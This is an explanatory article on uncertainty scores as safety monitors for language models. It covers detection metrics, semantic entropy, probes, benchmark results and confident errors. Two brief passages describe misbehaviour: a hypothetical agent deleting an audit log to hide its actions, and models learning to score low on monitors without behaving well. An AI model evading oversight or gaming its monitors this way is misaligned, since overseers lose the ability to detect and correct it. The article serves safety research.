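# Uncertainty estimates as safety monitors for language models, and the limits of AUC as a measure of their usefulness

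## What a safety monitor has to catch, and how a detector is judged

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Its mistakes are usually as fluent as its correct answers, so readers often cannot tell them apart. Uncertainty quantification is a branch of machine learning that aims to give each output a score that rises with the chance that the output is wrong. Researchers would like to use this score as an alarm, so that when it is too high, another part of the system holds the answer back or sends it to a person. There are dozens of ways to compute such a score, and researchers mostly compare them by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUROC), which measures how well the score ranks failures above acceptable outputs. Whether uncertainty is the right thing to monitor and whether a good AUC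 makes a good alarm both depend on what the alarm is for.

A monitor is a system that watches a model while people are using it and triggers a response when something looks wrong. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes monitors for drones and self-driving cars, which run alongside the vision model and raise an alert when they classify its reading of the scene as hazardous. By their account, a good monitor makes the system safer without reducing its availability, meaning its ability to carry out its mission. A monitor that kept a drone on the ground would prevent collisions but fail this standard, because the drone could not do its job.

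Language models can be monitored in more places. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware, the user's interactions, the inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer). In the simplest arrangement, described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a company runs each chatbot reply through a classifier for unsafe text before the user sees it. The same document reports that nearly all frontier systems are monitored in some way, though the rigour varies.

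The response to an alarm also varies. Bengio and colleagues mention logging the event, filtering or modifying the content, flagging the activity as abnormal, shutting the system down and triggering a failsafe. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling software tools, and a monitor can intervene before an agent acts. The guardrails covered in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) inspect a proposed action and then block, rewrite or escalate it. An alarm can also go back to the agent, which may then defer, re-plan, ask or stop (Lin, Lan and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

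A false alarm does more harm with some of these responses than with others. An unnecessary log entry does almost none, an unnecessary review takes a few minutes of a person's attention, and an unnecessary shutdown may lose a day's work. Bengio and colleagues note that a human in the loop is often impractical, for instance in a chat application with millions of users, and that human reviewers show automation bias, a tendency to trust the system more than it deserves. Human review is therefore a realistic option only if the monitor flags few cases.

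### Wrong answers, harmful outputs, harmful acts

The word "failure" covers at least three different things here, and a monitor that catches one of them may be blind to another.

The most familiar failure a safety monitor has to catch is a wrong answer, usually called a hallucination. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term both for content that is factually incorrect and for content that isn't grounded in the context the user supplied. For example, a model hallucinates if it invents a court case, or if it summarises a contract and adds a clause that isn't in it.

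A harmful output is text that does damage if somebody reads it or acts on it. It can be accurate, and an accurate bomb recipe is much more dangerous than a wrong one. One can't always tell from the text alone whether an output is harmful. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies. The same accurate reply can serve education and defence, but it can also inform an attacker.

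*What Can Be Enforced?* points out that agents now send email, move money and edit files. Deleting an agent's text does not reverse a bank transfer it has made. Lin and colleagues note that each step of an agent's work builds on its own earlier outputs, so an early mistake spreads through everything that follows. They worry about mistakes made early, confidently and irreversibly. A confidence score attached to the final answer arrives too late to help with those, so the score has to be available during the run, when the agent can still be stopped.

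Harmful acts also have more than one cause. An agent might delete the wrong folder because it misread a file path, which is a malfunction similar in kind to a wrong answer. Another agent might read the path correctly and delete an audit log because the log would have exposed what it was doing. Bengio and colleagues use the term misalignment for a system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values, as the second agent does. The two deletions may look alike from the outside, but only the first appears to involve confusion that a score could measure.

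(The categories overlap, of course. A wrong drug dose is both a wrong answer and a harmful output, and if an agent places the order it becomes a harmful act as well.)

Evidence from one setting may not apply in another. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* cites findings that the same models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents than as chatbots. Errors also differ in their consequences. Guerin and colleagues observe that evaluations of classification monitors most commonly assume every misclassification affects safety equally, which they think is often false. For example, a car's vision system that misses a pedestrian on the sidewalk has made an error but has not necessarily created a hazard.

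### From a score to an alarm

A monitor contains a detector, a rule that gives each case a suspicion score. A case might be one answer, one proposed action or one whole conversation. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the score reaches it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey on robotic manipulation, gives this rule as s ≥ τ, where s is the failure score and τ the threshold. Kang and colleagues describe the same step for language models, with a detector that flags every output as a hallucination if its uncertainty is above a set threshold.

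The terms for judging alarms come from medicine and signal detection. A failure is called a "positive", as in a positive test for a disease. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and fails on 20 of them. A detector scores all 1,000 and, at the chosen threshold, raises an alarm for 114.

| | Failure | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 hits (true positives) | 98 false alarms (false positives) | 114 |
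| No alarm | 4 misses (false negatives) | 882 correct passes (true negatives) | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four ratios summarise the table.

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of failures that raise an alarm: hits / (hits + misses) = 16/20 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that raise an alarm: false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) = 98/980 = 10%.
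- Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures: hits / (hits + false alarms) = 16/114, or about 14%.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are failures: 20/1,000 = 2%.

People often confuse the first three measures. The true positive rate is the share of real failures that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures. A researcher with a labelled dataset can compute all three. The person on duty has no labels, only 114 alarms, and precision determines how many of them are worth investigating. Here, about six out of every seven turn out to be nothing. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it falls as failures become rarer, even if the detector's true and false positive rates stay the same.

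Accuracy, the share of cases an alarm gets right, is a poor measure of its usefulness when few cases call for an alarm. The alarm in the table is right 898 times out of 1,000 (16 hits and 882 correct passes), but one that never went off would be right 980 times.

The base rate is a property of the cases, so it is the same for any detector. The true positive rate, the false positive rate and the precision depend on both the detector and its threshold. With a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 19 of the 20 failures while raising 294 false alarms, for a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 30%. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Each threshold gives one pair of true and false positive rates, called an operating point. Guerin and colleagues, writing about classification monitors, treat a miss as a loss of safety and a false alarm as a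 loss of availability. Choosing an operating point therefore means deciding how much of one to give up for the other, and the properties of the score don't determine that choice.

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. A monitor used this way can also be judged by coverage and risk. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of questions the model answers and risk as the error rate on those answers. With the table above, a model that abstains at every alarm answers 886 cases, a coverage of 88.6%. Four of those answers are failures, so the risk is about 0.45%, compared with 2% without the monitor. Whether this reduction is worthwhile depends on how useful the 98 needlessly withheld answers would have been and how much harm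 the four remaining failures do.

### Why uncertainty

A detector can use any signal that correlates with failure. An unsafe-text classifier looks for text that resembles unsafe text, and it works to the extent that somebody has collected the right examples beforehand. The same limitation affects training a model to resist attack: as Bengio and colleagues explain, developers need specific examples of a failure mode before they can train against it, and the result is a cat-and-mouse game. Uncertainty seems to offer a way out. A score that rises whenever a model is out of its depth would, in principle, need no list of the ways in which it can get there. (Some uncertainty methods do train on labelled errors, and for those the attraction is weaker.)

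Uncertainty is also appealing because the signal comes from the model itself. Kang and colleagues contrast it with methods that check an answer against the internet or a second model. An uncertainty score can use the probabilities the model gives to its own words, how much its answers agree when a user repeats a question, its internal activations, or its stated confidence. The score also comes in degrees, unlike a verdict of "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated".

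When a model's confidence is low, it can decline to answer or get help. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), an introduction for policy readers, describes a dialogue in which ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon. A person reading the dialogue would have stopped trusting the chatbot by the second answer, and a program could presumably learn to do the same. Rudner and Toner imagine a chatbot that shows a confidence score beside each answer and a self-driving car that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. Such a system would be useful where it performs well, without causing harm where it performs badly.

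Rudner and Toner's main caveat is distribution shift, the difference between the data developers use to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. A car trained to drive in San Francisco may drive worse in a Boston winter because its training included no snow, and there is no guarantee that its uncertainty estimates will stay reliable there. They also point out that several models trained separately can agree on the same incorrect answer, which gives a false impression of confidence, and that much of the earlier research dealt with images and simple tables. Language adds complications because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can express the same answer. They advise designing every system on the assumption that a highly confident output may still be wrong.

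Monitoring can also become unreliable once developers train a system against the monitor's scores, according to research cited by Bengio and colleagues. The model can learn to get low scores without behaving well.

An "uncertainty-based monitor" can also mean either a monitor that reads the model's uncertainty about its own output or one that reports uncertainty about its own verdict. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies the second kind as a research gap. Current deterministic monitors for agents return only "block" or "allow", while a monitor that returned a probability of violation would let a deployer set the level of risk to accept. An agent may have low uncertainty about which file to delete while the monitor has high uncertainty about whether the policy permits the deletion. The four premises below are about the model's uncertainty.

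### The argument in four premises

The case for choosing an uncertainty monitor by its AUC depends on four claims. Researchers seldom list all four together, and they assume some more often than they state them.

1. When a model errs, its uncertainty is raised. Kang and colleagues give the reasoning. Epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of knowledge and that more data could in principle reduce, is on their view closely tied to hallucination, because a model that has to produce an answer where it lacks knowledge is more likely to make something up.

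2. Dangerous behaviour raises it too. This claim extends the alarm from wrong answers to harmful outputs and harmful acts. Rudner and Toner's hope for systems that are harmless wherever they perform badly seems to need some version of it, and so does any plan to use uncertainty as a general safety signal for agents.

3. AUC shows how well the score separates failures from the rest. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes the measure in nearly those words, with hallucinations as the failures. It is the primary metric in two benchmarks for hallucination detectors, *OpenHalDet* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026). A value of 0.5 corresponds to random scores and 1.0 to perfect separation.

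4. A high AUC means a usable alarm. Kang and colleagues explain that the literature prefers measures like AUC, which need no threshold, because they allow more robust comparisons across models and datasets. The premise takes the winner of such a comparison and puts it to work, at some particular threshold, on some particular stream of cases.

Anyone who accepts all four premises can choose a monitor by picking the one with the highest AUC. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about language models, so testing them requires experiments on those models. Much of what we can know about premises 3 and 4, which concern a statistic and its use, follows from arithmetic on tables like the one above.

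## How uncertainty is measured in a language model

Researchers have to derive a measure of a language model's uncertainty because the model does not come with a single number for it, and their methods need different kinds of access. White-box methods use token probabilities, activations or weights, while black-box methods use only the model's output text. A company that runs its own model can use either kind, but a customer who uses a model through an API may get only text.

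### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product over its L tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁ … y_L₋₁, x)

The simplest uncertainty score is 1 − P(y | x). It requires access to the model's probabilities, but almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2025) calls it a strong baseline that many studies neglect.

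Its obvious flaw is that long answers look uncertain just because they are long. A one-token answer with probability 0.8 gets an uncertainty of 0.2. A ten-token sentence in which every token has probability 0.8 gets 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The usual repair is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up:

length-normalised likelihood = exp[(1/L) × Σ ln P(each token)]

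Both answers now get 0.8. Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by this number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also use this normalisation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but admit it has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives the year a bridge opened, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of the other nine tokens but only 0.2 to the year. The sentence's normalised likelihood is about 0.84, higher than that of the sentence above, although the year is close to a guess. Mean token entropy, a related score, has the same weakness because it averages, across all steps, how widely the probability spreads over the whole vocabulary.

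Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, is meant to count only the tokens that change the meaning. At each position, it swaps in the model's most probable alternatives, and a second, small model checks whether the claim still means the same. The position's score is the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the total probability of those that either keep it or contradict it. If the year in the text has probability 0.2 and contradictory years have 0.6 between them, that position scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the scores at all positions. The method needs token probabilities and the small model, but the language model doesn't have to generate more answers.

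### Asking the model

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had language models grade their own answers. In the simplest version of their method, P(True), a second prompt shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true. The score is

U = 1 − P("True" | question, answer)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the reply "True". This takes one extra call and access to the probability of one token. Without that access, one can put the question several times and count how often the reply is "True". Vashurin and colleagues report that Kadavath's team found it better than sequence probability on a variety of tasks, for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

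Farquhar and colleagues use a version that takes more computation. They sample several answers, list them in the prompt, and ask the model whether the most probable one is true. They also include up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. The method therefore needs some labelled data and at least as many samples as the agreement methods below.

The black-box method that needs the least computation is to have the model state its confidence in words or numbers, which takes one or two calls. If it writes 85%, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues includes several variants from Tian and colleagues (2023). The model can give its confidence in the same reply as its answer or in a second turn, and for one guess or several. It can also use a phrase such as "likely", which a fixed scale converts to a number.

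*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection to P(True) that seems to apply to stated confidence as well. The score depends on the model's ability to assess itself, not on anything that happened while it was producing the answer. The judgement therefore adds its own uncertainty to that of the answer, and a model that is bad at answering a question may well be bad at grading its answer.

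### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call an arbitrary wrong answer like this a confabulation, and asking the question again is a natural way to find one.

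The crudest agreement score is 1 minus the share of the most common answer. Another counts how many different meanings turn up. A finer one compares every answer with every other, gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and subtracts the average from 1:

U = 1 − (1/K²) × Σ similarity(answer i, answer j), over all i and j from 1 to K

Papers call this last score Deg or DegMat, because it uses the "degree matrix" of a graph whose nodes are the answers. A fourth score, EigV, also uses the table of similarities and gives a continuous version of the number of distinct meanings. Similarity can be measured by word overlap, which takes almost no compute, or by a model trained to compare sentences.

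All of these methods are black-box and work with any model that can be sampled repeatedly, but they require K answers instead of one. For an agent that clicks on a screen, the equivalent is to measure how widely repeated clicks scatter. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 27 methods, excludes one set of these scores from its main comparison because they are most reliable with ten or more randomly sampled clicks, and its data had fewer.

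### Semantic entropy, worked through

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "naive entropy" for entropy computed over the exact strings a model produces, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as disagreement. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning into clusters and then computes the entropy over the clusters.

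Suppose a user asks when a small-town bridge opened.

1. The model answers the question ten times. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1, a setting that leaves plenty of randomness. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and that is the answer they grade.
2. A second model sorts the ten answers by meaning. Six put the opening in 1931, three in 1913 and one in 1930.
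3. Each cluster gets a probability equal to its share of the answers: p = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
4. The entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over the clusters.

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning form one cluster with p = 1, so the entropy is ln 1 = 0. Ten answers with different meanings give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

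This is the discrete version, which needs only text. The standard version also needs token probabilities. It weights each answer by its length-normalised likelihood, adds up the weights within each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

Different scores computed from the same ten answers can rank different cases as more worrying. In the table, answers with the same meaning count as identical, and all others count as completely different.

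| How ten answers divide | 1 − largest share | Number of meanings | 1 − average similarity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.60 | 1.23 |
| all different | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

By the first score the even split is more suspicious than 6, 3, 1, and by the other three it is less so.

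#### How the clusters form

Sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is. Two answers go into the same cluster only if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

Two answers belong in the same cluster only if each entails the other. "It opened on 4 May 1931" entails "It opened in 1931", but not the reverse, and somebody who asked for the exact date would care about the difference. The algorithm compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster. Ten answers take 9 comparisons if all agree and 45 if none do, and each comparison requires two entailment checks. For these checks, Farquhar and colleagues tried a small model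 trained for entailment as well as general-purpose language models, and settled on GPT-3.5.

Any mistake in sorting the answers into clusters affects the score, and clusters that are too fine make it too high. In one case, some answers to a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave 1 October 1998, and others gave just 1998. The algorithm put them in separate clusters, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. If ten answers all give the right year and five of them add the day, splitting them into two clusters raises the entropy from 0 to 0.69.

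Clusters that are too coarse hide real differences between answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, describes a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. In the bridge example, merging the two largest clusters would cut the entropy from 0.90 to 0.33. The group recommends checking examples from one's own use before relying on the method.

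OATML estimates that generating the extra answers and comparing them takes about ten times as much computation as answering once, even though five samples are usually enough.

Measuring uncertainty in a paragraph takes extra steps, because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims and have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the original claim counts as a fourth answer. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy across its questions.

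### Open questions and missing knowledge

Suppose a user asks for a name for a grey cat, and in ten answers the model suggests Smoky six times, Misty three times and Ash once. The semantic entropy is 0.90, the same as for the bridge. All three names are fine, whereas at least four of the ten answers about the bridge must be false, but an alarm with its threshold at 0.8 would go off in both cases.

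The cat example shows aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself. Ou and colleagues give dialogue and storytelling as examples, where one prompt has many equally valid replies. Further training typically does not reduce this kind of uncertainty. The bridge example shows epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would be reduced by a document containing the answer.

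A monitor for wrong answers should measure only epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy of one model's answers includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not distinguish the two. This has little effect on the benchmarks below, because most of their questions have one right answer. It would matter much more for a general chatbot, which people often ask for advice, ideas and drafts.

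In principle, one can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training several models independently on the same data. The entropy of their pooled answers equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a remainder that measures how much the models disagree. Take two models and two possible answers, A and B. If each model splits evenly between A and B, the pooled entropy is 0.69 and the remainder is 0, because all the uncertainty is within the individual models. If one model always answers A and the other always answers B, the pooled entropy is still 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement between the models, which suggests that the training data did not settle the answer.

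Training several large models is too expensive for most purposes, so cheaper variants train small add-on modules for one shared model. As Rudner and Toner warned, separately trained models can also make the same mistake. Ou and colleagues consider the two-way division too crude for language models, because both kinds of uncertainty act through the same token probabilities and are hard to separate afterwards. They propose sorting uncertainty instead by whether it enters through the prompt, the model's parameters, the token probabilities or the sampling rule. This helps a developer see which component a method measures, though it doesn't by itself distinguish the cat case from the bridge case.

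### Probes on activations

While a model processes text, it represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers, its activations or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on such lists. The usual choice is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights and b a constant. Once trained, the probe takes almost no compute to run and doesn't require the model to generate further answers. It needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who receives only text cannot use it.

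The most direct design is an accuracy probe, which learns from answers marked right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train their probe to predict semantic entropy instead, so they don't need to know the correct answers. For each training question, they store the hidden state from one answer, sample ten further answers and compute the semantic entropy. They then divide the entropies into a high and a low group, using the cut-off that gives the least squared deviation within the groups, and train the probe to predict the group. The sampling happens only in training. In use, the probe estimates semantic entropy from a single answer instead of ten.

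The probes separated the high and low groups with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. They worked almost as well on the hidden state just before the first word of the answer, so a system could decline a question before writing any of the answer. Some of the highest AUCs came from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, because it contains many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy, since few answers are possible, so a probe that merely recognises a yes-or-no question would score well.

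A further experiment supports the idea that the probes detect missing knowledge. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and the actual semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no prompts with passages.

The two kinds of probe were about equally good at finding wrong answers on datasets they had trained on. The average differences ranged from 2.0 points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 in favour of semantic entropy probes, where an AUC of 1.0 is 100 points. On unfamiliar datasets, the semantic entropy probes led by 2.2 to 10.5 points, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest this may be because accuracy probes learn shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as which subjects the model is good at.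 Both kinds of probe still did worse than methods that sample ten answers.

There is also an older approach that needs no labels. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the hidden states of the training data, and the score is the distance of a new input from the centre:

U = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. This should catch unfamiliar inputs, but in the tests by Vashurin and colleagues most methods of this type did poorly at spotting bad answers.

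### How the methods compare

The result that made semantic entropy well known comes from Farquhar and colleagues. They ran six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. They left out the passages in which the answers appear, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUCs for detecting wrong answers were:

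- semantic entropy: 0.790
- P(True), in the expensive version: 0.698
- naive entropy: 0.691
- an accuracy probe: 0.687

The AUC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and this consistency was perhaps more impressive than its average. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might catch up on very capable models. They also tested GPT-4 on 150 claims from biographies it had written about 21 lesser-known people. The discrete version of semantic entropy had the best AUC there too, although P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

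Those models are now several generations old, and later comparisons have not produced a stable winner.

Vashurin and colleagues tested about 30 methods on question answering, translation and summarisation, mainly with Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. For most tasks they report a prediction rejection ratio instead of an AUC. This ratio measures how much the average quality improves as one discards the most uncertain answers, with 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding in the ideal order. Plain sequence probability scored 0.71 on answers of one or two characters but only 0.26 on answers of more than 210 characters, while the average-similarity score was nearly the same on both, at 0.64 and 0.63.

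Which method worked better also depended on the type of question. For models treated as black boxes, including GPT-4o-mini, agreement among samples clearly beat self-assessment on trivia and on questions about conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stated confidence did better, possibly because samples have little room to disagree when there are only four answers to choose from.

AUCs are available for single claims in generated biographies, where GPT-4 marked which claims were unsupported. For Mistral 7B in English, claim-conditioned probability had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability and 0.62 for P(True). For Yi 6B, a Chinese model, claim-conditioned probability had an AUC of 0.61, level with P(True), while sequence probability was close to chance at 0.51.

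The most striking reversals are in the benchmark by Ou and colleagues, which covers 21 methods. These are their AUCs on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for four small models that answer without reasoning first:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
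| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 1 − average similarity (Deg) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

P(True) is the best of the methods tested on Qwen3-4B, but it does no better than chance on Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size answering the same questions. A developer who chose P(True) for its results on Qwen3-4B would therefore gain nothing by using it to monitor Llama-3.2-3B.

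Sampling methods vary less from model to model here, and Ou and colleagues rank Deg and EigV first overall, on an average of seven measures. But these two do not lead on every task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, semantic entropy scored 0.47 with Qwen3-4B and Deg scored 0.48, while a method that combines agreement with self-assessment reached 0.76. With margins of error of around four or five points, the first two scores are indistinguishable from chance. A likely reason is that the clustering step uses a model trained to compare ordinary sentences, which is poorly suited to judging whether two programs do the same thing.

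It is unclear how far this extends to today's strongest models. The self-assessment methods worked better on the larger model of each family, which fits what Farquhar and colleagues saw with P(True). Rankings from models of 1 to 4 billion parameters may well understate how good these methods are on stronger models.

Even uncertainty measures in the same table may not be fully comparable. On Llama-3.2-1B, sequence probability and stated confidence have nearly the same AUC (0.62 and 0.60), but the model's accuracy, averaged over all levels of rejection, is 35% with sequence probability and 19% with stated confidence. This gap is hard to explain unless the two measures were applied to different sets of answers, which could happen if asking the model for its confidence changes its answers.

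Implementation can matter too. Eccentricity, another score based on the similarity between samples, is among the three best black-box methods in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues. In the benchmark by Ou and colleagues, it has an AUC of 0.26 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, far below chance. Reversing the score's sign would raise its AUC to 0.74, so a difference in how the two teams coded it seems more likely than a real failure of the method.

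## Errors made with high confidence

The first premise, that a model's uncertainty is higher when it errs, holds best for confabulations, such as the guesses about when the small-town bridge opened. No single year gets most of the probability, so uncertainty scores based on token probabilities and those based on agreement between answers both rise.

Uncertainty estimates miss an error when a model puts most of its probability on one wrong answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95. Ten samples will all be "Sydney" about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the semantic entropy estimated from them is then 0. The scores would look the same if the model gave "Ottawa" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Canada, because sequence probability and the agreement scores depend only on how the model spreads its probability over answers. Drawing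 more samples doesn't help, because that only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.95.

Several things can produce such a peak. The training text may repeat a popular misconception. The model may make a systematic reasoning error, such as leaving out the same step in every unit conversion, so that ten attempts give the same wrong number. The world may also have changed since training, so that a model trained before an election keeps naming the previous office-holder. The experiments below use factual questions, so the argument about reasoning errors and changed conditions relies mainly on the arithmetic above.

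Training may also make wrong answers more consistent. According to Chakrabarti's summary in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that evaluations reward guessing over abstention. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, the same guess would average −0.8.

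Training a model for a higher score favours making the same guess every time. Suppose its probabilities for three answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and these match the chances that each is right. If a correct answer earns one point, sampling in those proportions earns 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 points on average, while always giving the first answer earns 0.40. Once the model always gives the first answer, its samples no longer differ, but it is still wrong 60% of the time.

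### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may give the same wrong answer consistently because it doesn't know the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a different case, in which a model answers a question correctly with one prompt but gives a confident wrong answer with another. They tested seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

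1. The model answers each question six times, once by taking the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. Simhi and colleagues count the answer as known only if the model gets it right consistently.
2. The model gets the question again after a different introduction. In one version, somebody with a big school project asks for help in a childlike tone. In the other, a student named Bob, the weaker of two friends, is taking a hard test, and the text contains some spelling mistakes.
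3. The researchers collect the wrong answers and throw out near misses such as synonyms. This removes 10–45% of the apparent errors.
4. They measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. The threshold for "certain" is the value that minimises the number of certain wrong answers plus uncertain right ones.

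For step 4 they used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors are rarer in the natural mix, so using it would have lowered the threshold and made more errors count as certain. Their choice therefore makes their hypothesis harder to support.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Calling these errors "certain" can overstate the model's confidence. For Mistral 7B with the childlike prompt, the threshold on the first token's probability was only 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. The result for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral is more worrying, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. One would expect this if later training makes the model give its guesses higher probabilities.

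Confident errors recur on the same questions across prompts more often than chance would predict, which suggests that they are not just the random misses any threshold produces when the score separates imperfectly. Of the TriviaQA questions on which the instruction-tuned Mistral made a confident error with at least one of the two prompts, 36% produced one with both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 8%.

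*HACK*, a successor study by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), checked whether the six-answer test really measures knowledge. On TriviaQA, three base models got all six answers right for about 66% of questions and all six wrong for about 30%, with very few in between. The researchers then steered the models by adding a vector to their activations as they wrote. The vector pointed from the average activation for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the fact. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones, which suggests that the six-answer test does measure knowledge, though imperfectly.

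The new prompts were also more natural, and some explicitly asked for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Across prompts, models and question sets, the error rate on known questions ranged from 3.7% to 13.9%, and with realistic prompts the models made 9–43% of their errors with high certainty.

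The second range is a share of errors, not of all answers. For Mistral 7B with realistic prompts, multiplying the two rates gives high-confidence errors on roughly 0.9% of known questions on TriviaQA and 3.6% on Natural Questions. A monitor is meant to catch bad answers even when they are this rare.

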